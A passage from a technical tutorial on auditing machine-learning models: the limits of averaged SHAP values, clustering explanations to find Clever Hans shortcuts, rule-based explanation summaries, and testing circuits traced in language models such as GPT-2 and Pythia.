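The guarantee is much weaker for averages that are small but not zero. If a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the shuffled average for a feature is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. On a loan form with 30 features, d² is 900, so the average would have to be about 0.00001 or less to guarantee a typical error below 0.1 (a squared error of 0.01). The error is also averaged over shuffled applications, so it could be much larger on real applications if they make up only a small part of the shuffled ones.

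The shuffled average can also be too cautious. In the example, x₂ gets 0.5 as well, though nobody needs it to predict the output for a real input. A high value may reflect only what the model does with impossible applications. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features. Their examples are constructed, so they don't show how often ordinary trained models hide a dependence this way. But a bank could hide one on purpose, and others have already made an unfair model look fair by using outputs on unreal inputs.

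Another option is to fill the gaps only with values that fit what has been revealed. Sarpong and Commey call this the conditional version and point out that it agrees with the ordinary one only when the features are independent. In the four-input example, it gives x₁ all the credit. But it also gives credit to features that the model never uses. If a loan model uses the branch where somebody applied but not their postcode, and branch and postcode always match, the conditional version splits the credit equally between them. This helps an auditor who suspects discrimination through a stand-in for postcode, but misleads one who is checking whether the model uses postcode itself. A report of average SHAP values should therefore state how the software filled the gaps.

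### Losing the direction of an effect

Some researchers keep the signs when they average, hoping to learn which way a feature pushes the output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared such averages with SHAP values for individual sentences. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a tool that breaks the activity in one of the model's layers into 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers, a linear one and a small neural network, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative based on these features, and then computed SHAP values for the classifiers.

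To measure real effects, they turned off one feature at a time in GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The figures below are mean rank correlations between the SHAP values and these effects over 100 sentences, counting only features that were active in the sentence. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

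| Classifier | Effect to predict | SHAP values for the sentence | Signed average over 2,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Size | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear | Direction | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | Size | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | Direction | 0.09 | −0.44 |

For the linear classifier, the averages predicted the size of an effect about as well as the local values did, and for the neural network they predicted it better. The local values predicted the direction better in about nine sentences out of ten, and the averages tended to give the wrong direction. When Xie and Al-Moubayed included inactive features, the local values also appeared far better at predicting size, mainly because they show which features are active, and turning off an inactive feature has no effect.

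Arithmetic explains part of this result. For a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activity in the sentence and its average activity in a background sample. Averaging over many sentences gives the weight times the difference between the feature's average activity in those sentences and in the background sample. Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so that difference should be close to zero and its sign mostly due to chance. In a separate test on 116 features, the weights themselves had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects, while the averaged SHAP values had almost none.

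So the test is a good reason to distrust signed averages of SHAP values, but it is weaker evidence about other ways of summarizing direction. Even the local SHAP values were only weakly related to the measured effects, perhaps because the values explained the classifiers while the intervention changed GPT-2 itself. Results from different attribution methods also matched each other much more closely than they matched the measured effects, so an auditor can't confirm an average by computing it with several methods.

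### What to report beside an average

An average is more useful with other numbers alongside it. To show the direction of each feature's effect, *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical table. The auditor selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a weighted sum of those features to the model's outputs, with all variables on a common scale. The table lists each feature's weight and its confidence interval. It also reports fidelity, the share of the variation in the outputs that the weighted sum reproduces, and how much the weights change when the auditor refits them to resampled data.

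For g, both weights would be about 0.71, with a fidelity of 1. For f, the weights and the fidelity would all be zero, which clearly indicates that no simple statement about direction describes f accurately. The same happens when the output depends on the square of a feature, for example when a model penalizes both very low and very high values. Kim and colleagues use this case to prove that a feature can rank first by SHAP importance and still have a weight of exactly zero.

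They applied the table to random forests, a type of tree model, trained on seven standard datasets. For the output of a power plant, fidelity was 98% and every top feature had a clear direction. For bicycle rentals, fidelity was only 40%, and about a third of the top features had intervals that included zero. For California house prices, fidelity was fairly high, at about 80%, but the weights often changed a lot on resampled data, so an auditor should not rely on fidelity alone. The intervals also don't account for the auditor having chosen the features after seeing their SHAP values, so they are probably too narrow.

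A feature can change a model's predictions without making them more accurate. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, which uses the same formula as SHAP but applies it to the reduction in the model's average error instead of the model's output. Suppose a loan model gives extra points to people who apply by telephone, which is unrelated to repayment. Applying by telephone would have a clearly positive mean absolute SHAP value because it changes the scores, but its SAGE value would be zero or negative because those changes don't improve the predictions. SHAP therefore comes closer to supporting claims about what a model relies on, while SAGE is better for deciding which information is worth collecting. SAGE values don't show how features interact, though. If f and g each predicted their target perfectly,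 SAGE would divide the credit equally between x₁ and x₂ in both.

Reporting spread and subgroup averages matters most when an effect is rare. In the loan example, postcode has a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.69 inside the district and 0.007 elsewhere. Reporting both numbers would reveal a problem that is hidden in the overall mean of 0.014. An auditor who doesn't know which groups to compare can at least report the largest values alongside the mean and look up the applicants they belong to.

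Regional explanations are designed to find the groups automatically. For each case, Amoukou and Brunel's method compares the error of a model trained on all the features with that of one trained without a given feature. It then groups cases with similar results and averages within each group. They tested it on a model that uses one of two pairs of features, depending on a switch. The method identified the features in use 97% of the time, compared with 41% for SHAP and 50% for a single average over all cases. On a harder model with interactions, its success rate fell to 67%.

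For models like f, it also can't separate the cases where x₁ helps from those where it hurts, because removing either feature does the same damage in every case. Amoukou and Brunel suggest also recording whether each feature raised or lowered the output. That would not be enough here, because the inputs (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) would get identical records. An easier approach is to divide the cases by the value of x₂ and measure the effect of x₁ in each half, which gives +2 in one and −2 in the other. With 30 features there are 435 pairs to check this way, and interaction values can suggest where to start.

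In text, an auditor must also decide how to count words that appear in some documents and not in others. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) studies this for anchors made of single words. Adding up how often each word serves as an anchor favors common words such as "the", which are occasionally picked by mistake. Dividing that total by the number of times the word appears favors rare words, since a word that occurs once and is an anchor gets a perfect score. The paper proposes a statistical model that allows for some mistaken anchors, but printing both counts beside each word would also let a reader distinguish words that often influence the model from words that scored well by chance.

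## Grouping explanations and turning patterns into tested rules

The models f = x₁ × x₂ and g = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ have identical average SHAP values, but grouping their individual explanations reveals a difference. Across the four possible inputs, f has only two different explanations, (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), while g has four. An auditor can find these groups without knowing beforehand which ones to look for. But grouping only collects similar explanations. One group for f contains the inputs (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and someone still has to notice that the two features match in both, turn this into a claim about the model, and test it.

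### Clustering heatmaps

In the best-known example, grouping exposed an image classifier that recognized horses partly by a copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both were highly accurate on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. To explain each answer, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that starts with the output score and divides it up backward through the model until every pixel has a share. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ and received a contribution zᵢⱼ from each unit i in the layer below, then unit i gets

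Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

The shares add up to the original score, and showing them as colors gives a heatmap. For one photograph, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Researchers call this kind of reliance on an incidental cue a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

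Reading heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, and find groups with many links inside them and few between them. This is called spectral clustering.
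4. Choose the number of groups from the eigenvalues, which are numbers that the clustering software calculates from the links. Completely separate groups give one eigenvalue of zero each, so a large jump after the fourth eigenvalue suggests four distinct groups.

A person then looks at a few groups instead of hundreds of heatmaps. Because the method compares heatmaps, it groups pictures by what the classifier used rather than by what they show. For the Fisher vector classifier, it found four groups of horse pictures. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two, they highlighted the tag, with portrait-format photographs in one group and landscape-format photographs in the other.

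The researchers edited the pictures to confirm that the tag mattered. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's answer but barely changed the neural network's. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are strong evidence that the tag can decide the answer. An auditor would need to make the same edits to a large random sample of photographs to learn how often it does.

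The neural network also had a fault. It needs square images, so software pads the edges of each photograph, and photographs of airplanes mostly get a plain blue border. Clustering suggested that the network was using this border to recognize airplanes. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object in the collection. Changing the padding changed the network's output considerably.

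The groups depend on how the software compares explanations. The tag probably formed two groups because shrinking portrait and landscape photographs to the same shape puts it in different places, so an auditor can't take the number of groups as the number of strategies. Rare behavior can also go unnoticed. A random sample of 300 loan explanations would include about three from the district whose applicants the model always rejects, too few to form a noticeable group. Clustering software can also sort meaningless explanations into groups, so repeating the analysis on a randomized model is worthwhile.

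### Models trained without labels

Later work has looked for Clever Hans effects in models that learn without labeled examples. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that flag unusual images and found that each was sometimes right for the wrong reasons, which differed from model to model. Combining several models reduced the problem.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to models that turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. A fault in such a model can spread to every program built on it. The researchers explained why a model treats two images as similar, rather than clustering heatmaps. Their method finds pairs of regions, one in each image, that jointly contribute to the similarity score.

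One of the models, PubMedCLIP, had learned from medical images and their captions. The researchers used it to build a classifier that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy. The test images came from two collections. The classifier made no mistakes on one, but on the other it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without the disease. Writing on the images may be the reason, since the explanations traced PubMedCLIP's high similarity scores for pairs of COVID-19 images to writing on both. The 40% comes from only 25 images, so the true rate is quite uncertain, but the gap between the two collections is too large to ignore.

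The evidence is stronger for CLIP, a general-purpose model that also relied on writing in images. A classifier built on CLIP identified types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every picture. When they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0%. This supports the explanation that the logo's text caused the errors, because removing those parts would not have helped if the logo had caused them in some other way.

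A similar test with fish is less convincing. The explanations showed that several models responded to the people in the pictures rather than the fish. When the researchers kept only photographs with people and rebalanced the types of fish, one model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. But these were different photographs, which may have been harder for other reasons, and a model trained with labels also lost two percentage points.

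Averaging explanations was enough to reveal one of the faults. A simple program looked for manufacturing defects by comparing each product image with pictures of faultless products. Its explanations, averaged over all the defective items, showed that it relied partly on very fine detail unrelated to the defects. When the researchers switched to image-resizing software that smooths such detail, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every image first almost entirely fixed the problem. Averaging worked here because the fault affected all the images in much the same way, unlike the faults involving the copyright tag and the loan model's district.

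### Having physicians describe the differences

Heatmaps are most useful when the important feature can be identified by its location. A heatmap that highlights a mole doesn't show whether the mole's color, border or texture mattered. People also tend to look at very few heatmaps. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, notes that several groups who built COVID-19 classifiers for X-rays reported only one to three each.

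*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five programs far more systematically. The programs, two of which were smartphone apps, distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. A journal published the audit later that year as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

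The researchers used altered photographs as counterfactual explanations. For each of the five classifiers, they trained one image generator on ordinary photographs and another on photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. From each original, a generator made one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The researchers included a photograph only if this worked for all five classifiers without visible flaws. They used 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermatoscope images, which gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

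Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they recorded which image looked more like melanoma and what differed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into a standard list. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from the list or add new descriptions. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take one person about 24 hours.

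Each classifier's table showed how often each attribute differed and in which direction. Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for all five, appearing in more than half of the pairs. It usually made the classifiers more likely to answer "malignant", as it would a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type missing from its training data. The classifiers also responded to things that dermatologists don't normally use, including the texture of the surrounding skin, the amount of hair, and how pink the whole image was. The same attribute could have opposite effects in different classifiers, so a combined table would have been misleading.

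The researchers confirmed one of these patterns by changing the color of all 20,260 dermatoscope images in the collection and running the classifiers again. Pinker images led to more benign answers from the classifier DeepDerm and more malignant ones from the app Scanoma, as the counterfactuals had suggested. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that this validates the attributes they identified. The test is strong evidence about color, but they could not reliably add or remove most of the other attributes without changing something else. For those attributes, the evidence is that the classifier's answer changed when several things in the image changed together.

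The frequencies also don't measure how strongly an attribute affects a classifier, because they depend partly on what the generator tends to alter and what a dermatologist can see. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for the classifier SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs, but the color test had its largest effect on DeepDerm. It can also be unclear which attribute a classifier is responding to. Darker surrounding skin made all five classifiers more likely to answer "malignant", but the images could not show whether this was a response to skin tone or to lighting. Either would be a serious fault, but each would need a different repair.

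Finding a pattern does not explain why a classifier learned it. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior authors, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that the training images may have included many melanomas on hairy skin, which might explain some of the results for ordinary photographs. But in dermatoscope images, hair was usually associated with a benign answer, so the dermatoscope training images would need to have had the opposite bias.

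### Rules with measured error rates

A dermatologist's list shows which attributes matter but doesn't predict the explanation of the next image. The framework by Zhou and colleagues, called ExSum, requires such predictions. An ExSum rule has two parts, a condition that picks out certain features and a range that should contain their attribution values. In the example from the film review, the condition is "words at least as positive as 'memorable'" and the range is 0.48 to 1. Three measures describe the quality of a rule:

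- Coverage is the share of all words in the dataset that meet the condition.
- Validity is the share of those words whose attribution value falls in the range.
- Sharpness is 1 minus the share of all words, whether or not they meet the condition, whose value falls in the range.

Without sharpness, anyone could get perfect validity by choosing a range that contains every possible value. (The exact definition leaves out the value of the word being predicted, so that a rule isn't penalized for correctly predicting a very common value such as zero.) The two versions of the rule for positive words have these scores:

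| Range | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The first version is almost always wrong, but there is some truth behind it. Very positive words are about 15 times as likely as words in general to have a value of 0.48 or more, which only 0.2% of all words reach. An auditor could make either version look excellent by reporting only one measure, sharpness for the first or validity for the second.

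Zhou and colleagues then simulated three kinds of reader to test how well people could expect to generalize from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. The first starts with a belief, for example that filler words have values within 0.05 of zero, and adjusts it to fit the cases. The second ignores prior beliefs and uses the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed values. The third makes a separate rule for each word, allowing 0.03 on either side of the values seen. The table gives each reader's average validity on new sentences, over five random selections of cases.

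| How the reader makes rules | 1 case | 10 cases | 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts a belief, positive words | 63% | 71% | 66% |
| Adjusts a belief, filler words | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| Uses observed range, positive words | 45% | 75% | 82% |
| Uses observed range, filler words | 73% | 84% | 86% |
| Makes a rule for each word | 41% | 68% | 78% |

A single case is not enough. For positive words, the validity of the observed range varied between selections with a standard deviation of 32 points. More cases helped the readers who followed the data but did little for the reader who started with a belief, because that belief was wrong and kept influencing the rule. Even after 30 cases, ranges designed to include 90% of the observed values included only 82% or 86% of new ones. Separate rules for each word fit the inspected cases perfectly, but this took more than 500 rules, which covered only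 about half of the words in new sentences, and similar words often had very different ranges. Choosing varied cases by submodular pick generally lowered validity, because it underrepresented common words.

To do better, the researchers wrote a summary of nine rules based on 300 sentences and tested it on 1,910 others. Each word follows the highest-priority rule that applies to it, and together the rules cover every word. Writing the summary took about three hours with their software, which adjusts the ranges to reach a chosen validity. Validity was 90.7% on the original sentences and 89.4% on the new ones, so it had hardly overfitted. But sharpness was only 26.2%, so a value drawn at random from the whole dataset would fall in the predicted range about 74% of the time. The summary is therefore only about 15 points better than chance, and Zhou and colleagues call it a crude understanding.

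For strongly negative adjectives, the rule reached 92% validity with a range of −1 to −0.06, and its sharpness was 83.5%. For weakly positive words, the range had to extend down to −0.11 because the model often treated them as slightly negative. Filler words made up almost half of all words, and their values leaned positive. The researchers think this is because SHAP hides words to measure their effect, and the model gives lower scores to the ungrammatical sentences that remain. Comparing the model's scores for clumsy and grammatical versions of the same sentences could test this.

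A second study used LIME explanations to summarize a model that decides whether two questions have the same meaning. Eleven rules reached 90.0% validity on about 40,000 new pairs, with a sharpness of 29.1%. The researchers expected a word that appears in both questions to have similar attribution values in each. The values were similar when the model answered "different", where a margin of 0.07 was enough for 90% validity, but the margin had to be 0.18 when it answered "same". This difference would be hard to notice by reading a few examples.

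ExSum measures whether a rule correctly predicts explanations, which is useful only if the explanations are faithful. It also judges rules by their average performance. In the loan model, the rule "postcode has a SHAP value within 0.01 of zero" would be 99% valid, and the 1% of failures would be exactly the applicants from the troublesome district. An auditor aiming for 90% validity would accept this rule. The software by Zhou and colleagues can list the cases where a rule fails, and an auditor should examine those cases, perhaps by clustering them, before treating them as noise.

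### A few simple models in place of hundreds

The surrogates that LIME and several other methods produce can make predictions for other cases too, so an auditor can check whether one applicant's surrogate also works for others. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, use this to replace hundreds of surrogates with a handful. Their software runs every surrogate on every case and records how far its prediction is from the complex model's output. For any chosen set S of surrogates, it then calculates two numbers:

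- C(S) is the share of cases for which at least one surrogate in S has an error below a chosen limit.
- L(S) is the average error when each case uses whichever surrogate in S fits it best.

The version that the researchers recommend looks for the set with the highest combined score

U(S) = ½ C(S) + ½ (L₀ − L(S)) / L₀

where L₀ is the error at the start, for example with a single surrogate. It searches greedily, as submodular pick does, and so also achieves at least 63% of the best possible score.

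The model f = x₁ × x₂ shows why a small set can work where an average fails. When x₂ is +1, the output equals x₁, and when x₂ is −1, it equals −x₁. Two surrogates, "x₁" and "−x₁", therefore reproduce f exactly if the auditor knows which one to use for each input. But since every output is +1 or −1, one of the two will always be right, so they would have perfect scores for C and L even if the model's outputs were random. These scores alone are weak evidence that the set describes the model, because the software uses the model's output to choose the best surrogate.

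Seppäläinen and colleagues therefore also tested the sets on new data. They gave each new case the surrogate assigned to the most similar original case, without using the complex model's output. They tried this on 12 datasets with several explanation methods. For many of them, about five surrogates matched the complex model as well as all 500 originals did, and adding more made little difference. In an artificial dataset with four clusters, each following a different formula, the chosen surrogates came close to the true formulas. In a simulation of particle collisions, four surrogates agreed well with what physicists know about the two types of particle the model had to distinguish.

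On a dataset about adults' incomes, the sets matched or outperformed those from other methods for combining surrogates. The software took seconds, while the earlier optimization program by Li and colleagues took at least several minutes. But a single weighted sum fitted to all the data had a lower average error on new cases than even the full collection of local surrogates, although it came within the error limit for only about 60% of cases. An auditor should therefore try one simple model before combining many, and should report both the average error and the share of cases within the limit.

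The method can also pass over small groups. If one more surrogate would bring 3% of ordinary applicants within the limit, the software may well select it before one that corrects the predictions for the 1% from the district. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores whether the cases assigned to a surrogate form a recognizable group. If those cases are scattered across all kinds of applicants, the auditor can imitate the model compactly but has no rule that a person could state.

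### Testing a pattern after finding it

An auditor can look for patterns with any of these methods, or just by reading explanations, because how a claim was found doesn't determine whether it is true. The auditor then has to test the claim on new cases, to measure how often the pattern occurs, and with interventions, to check whether the model depends on it.

Suppose an auditor explains 10,000 loan decisions and sets half of them aside. The auditor clusters the explanations in the first half and finds about 50 applicants whose explanations give postcode a large negative value, all from the same district. Before looking at the second half, the auditor writes down the claim "the model rejects everyone from this district". The second half contains about 50 more applicants from the district, all rejected. By the rule of three, the rate of exceptions is below about 6%, and 50 cases cannot support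 a tighter limit.

Interventions can provide many more cases. The auditor takes 300 approved applications from elsewhere, changes only the postcode to one in the district, and runs the model again. If the model rejects all 300, the rate of exceptions among such applications is below about 1%. These applicants may differ from the people who really live in the district, so the auditor still needs the held-out cases.

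The auditor can also make the opposite change and give the 50 rejected applicants postcodes outside the district. The model approves 70% of applicants from elsewhere, so if people in the district are otherwise similar, it would approve about 35 of the 50 and still reject about 15. The rule that the model rejects everyone from the district is true of all 50, but the postcode would have decided the outcome for only about 35 of them.

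## Combining circuits traced on single prompts

Changing the postcodes on loan applications can show that a model rejects people because of where they live, but explaining how it gets from the postcode to the rejection requires evidence from inside the model. Most research on these internal mechanisms is about language models. Researchers trace how a model computes the next word on particular prompts and hope the same explanation holds for every prompt of that type.

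### Finding a circuit by patching

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feedforward block, which transforms the information at each token. Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input. We can therefore draw the model as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one. A circuit is a small part of this graph.

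Take the prompt "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", and researchers call this task indirect object identification. To find out which components matter, they use activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record every component's output.
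2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that lacks the crucial information, for example one with different names, and record the outputs again.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one component's output with the one recorded in the second.

If "Mary" becomes much less likely in the third run, the answer depended on that component. Patching from the original run into the corrupted one tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer. Researchers can also test a single edge by replacing only what one component sends to one other component.

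Programs such as ACDC automate the search. ACDC goes through the edges one by one and discards each edge whose replacement barely changes the model's output, on average, across a set of example prompts. The remaining edges form the circuit, which depends on the example prompts, the corrupted prompts, and how much change the researchers tolerate.

The circuit can also depend on the order in which the program searches. Suppose a loan model computes the ratio of repayments to income by two separate routes, either of which is enough. Removing the first route doesn't change the output, so the program discards it and must then keep the second. If the program had started with the second route, it would have returned a circuit that shares no edges with this one.

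### The indirect-object circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. It includes "name movers", attention heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. The circuit became a standard example. Researchers mostly judged such circuits by their average performance over many prompts.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked at the worst cases instead, using the sampling method described earlier for limiting large errors. They fed the circuit an original prompt and the rest of the model a corrupted one, then compared the result with the output of the intact model. If the intact model gives token t a probability M(t) and the circuit gives it C(t), the divergence between them is

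Σₜ M(t) log(M(t) / C(t))

which is zero when the two agree on every token. Over a million pairs of prompts, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. For comparison, if the model were certain of "Mary", a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave "Mary" a probability of about 0.6%, and 14.64 would mean less than one in two million. The worst pairs often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, though they didn't identify those parts. Their prompts used only eight different objects, so others may cause even larger errors.

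This test was harsher than the original one, in which the corrupted prompts differed only in the names. Here they could also mention a different object and place. Some of the average divergence probably comes from that mismatch, so 5.15 probably overstates how far the circuit, as its discoverers defined it, diverges from the model. The gap between the average and the worst case is more informative, and it was much smaller for a circuit that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. Its highest divergence was 5.31, and even in the ten worst cases the circuit and the model had the same most likely answer.

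A circuit can also do well on average because it contains two mechanisms that each handle some of the prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. The method needs only one run of the model. Whenever an attention head focuses on a particular token, the method looks for the signals from earlier components that caused this. It removes those signals, most important first, until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the circuit's edges into that head, and the method then repeats the process for the components that sent them. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits averaged about 85 components and 154 edges.

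The researchers grouped the circuits by overlap, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. GPT-2's circuits formed two clear groups that matched the order of the names. The answer came first in one group ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave...") and second in the other ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave..."). In another small model, Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups that matched the wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

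The same name mover was important in both of GPT-2's groups, but it responded to different signals. When the answer came second, four attention heads marked it with a signal labeled "second item in a parallel pair". That signal can't identify an answer that comes first, and in those prompts the name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure. These labels are only suggestive, because a language model wrote them and just 63% of GPT-2's signals had labels that matched their strongest examples reliably better than they matched random text. Still, the finding shows that an averaged circuit, which would list the name mover once, can hide the fact that the head finds the name in two ways.

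### Circuits that differ but do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that a difference between circuits is not enough to prove that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for this task. They used a copying task in which the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten filler words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the model's training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed words in their natural proportions. The rule is the same in every condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

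The circuits looked specialized. Circuits for rarer words were larger in four of the five models, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, only about 27% of the edges appeared in all five conditions.

Yet the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges common to all five recovered much less, from 71% in the smallest model down to 14% in the largest. This is probably because the larger models have several routes to the same answer, as in the repayment ratio example, and ACDC keeps different ones on different runs. Circuits also varied when the search was repeated within a single band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs, but a circuit from one run worked about as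 well on the test prompts from another.

A common shortcut in testing circuits would have hidden this. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. In the largest model, the shortcut raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points. Testers should keep only the edges in the circuit.

### The transfer test

To find out whether two kinds of prompt use different mechanisms, researchers can check whether the circuit for one kind works on the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues start with the edges common to all conditions. They add the edges found in only one condition, then measure how much accuracy rises on that condition and on the others:

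transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the original condition

A transfer efficiency near 1 means that the added edges help on any of the prompts, so they aren't specialized, while a value near 0 means that they help only where the search found them. In the largest model, edges unique to one band raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest figure was 81%, for the smallest model.

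High transfer would mean little if the test couldn't detect a real difference, so the researchers also tried it on models with a known one. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, they disabled components and confirmed that copying and table lookup relied on different parts of the network. They then ran the same search and test.

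| | Copying task, largest model | Two-rule task, average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits from the same condition | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of circuits from different conditions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 97% | −6% |

Because the test clearly separated the two situations, the result for the copying task is much more convincing. On another task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, transfer efficiency was 94–99% in all five Pythia models.

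The test is also useful when a single circuit performs well on all inputs. The earlier loan model, for example, uses separate formulas for homeowners and renters. A circuit traced on all applicants would contain both calculations and could match the model perfectly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model uses one formula. An auditor who traced homeowners and renters separately would find that neither circuit worked for the other group.

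The circuits have to be small, because a circuit large enough to contain both mechanisms will transfer well even if the mechanisms are different. If transfer fails in only one direction, the result is ambiguous. In the largest Pythia model, circuits traced on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common ones, but only 72% in the reverse direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words.

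Franco and colleagues did not run a transfer test, so whether GPT-2 has two mechanisms for the indirect object remains open. The copying experiments don't settle it, because they varied only how common the words were and didn't examine the signals inside each component, where the most interesting differences between GPT-2's two groups are. A direct test would run the circuit from one name order on prompts with the other and swap the signals that reach the name mover. If the circuit still produced the correct names, the case for two mechanisms would be weak.

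### How much a circuit varies

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. In GPT-2 Small, they calculated the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt. The standard deviation between prompts was often about half the mean. With a common fast approximation, it was often larger than the mean.

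The researchers then resampled each set of prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.56, compared with about 0.8 when they used new or paraphrased prompts. The circuits also depended on the search settings. In a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the task about years, with only 3 edges in common. These circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively.

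Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This is sensible for claims about particular components, for instance if an engineer plans to remove one. It is too strict for claims about what the circuit computes, since the Pythia circuits overlapped far less and still worked on each other's prompts. Méloux's circuits for the indirect object in the same Llama model also gave different outputs from the full model on about 70% of prompts or more, so their instability is weak evidence about the model itself.

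One remedy is to keep only the parts that survive resampling. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete examples at random, run any search method on the rest, and repeat this many times. A component enters the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs select it. If more than τ of the runs reject it, it stays out, and in between the method makes no decision and leaves the component out of the final circuit. If each example has a probability p of deletion, the decisions are guaranteed to survive any r additions, removals or replacements in the set of examples, where

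r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Suppose p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, so r is 5. If somebody edits five examples, a run will delete all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the edits then make no difference. The edits can therefore change the outcome of at most 41% of runs. A component selected by at least 95% of runs before the edits will still be selected by at least 54%, a majority.

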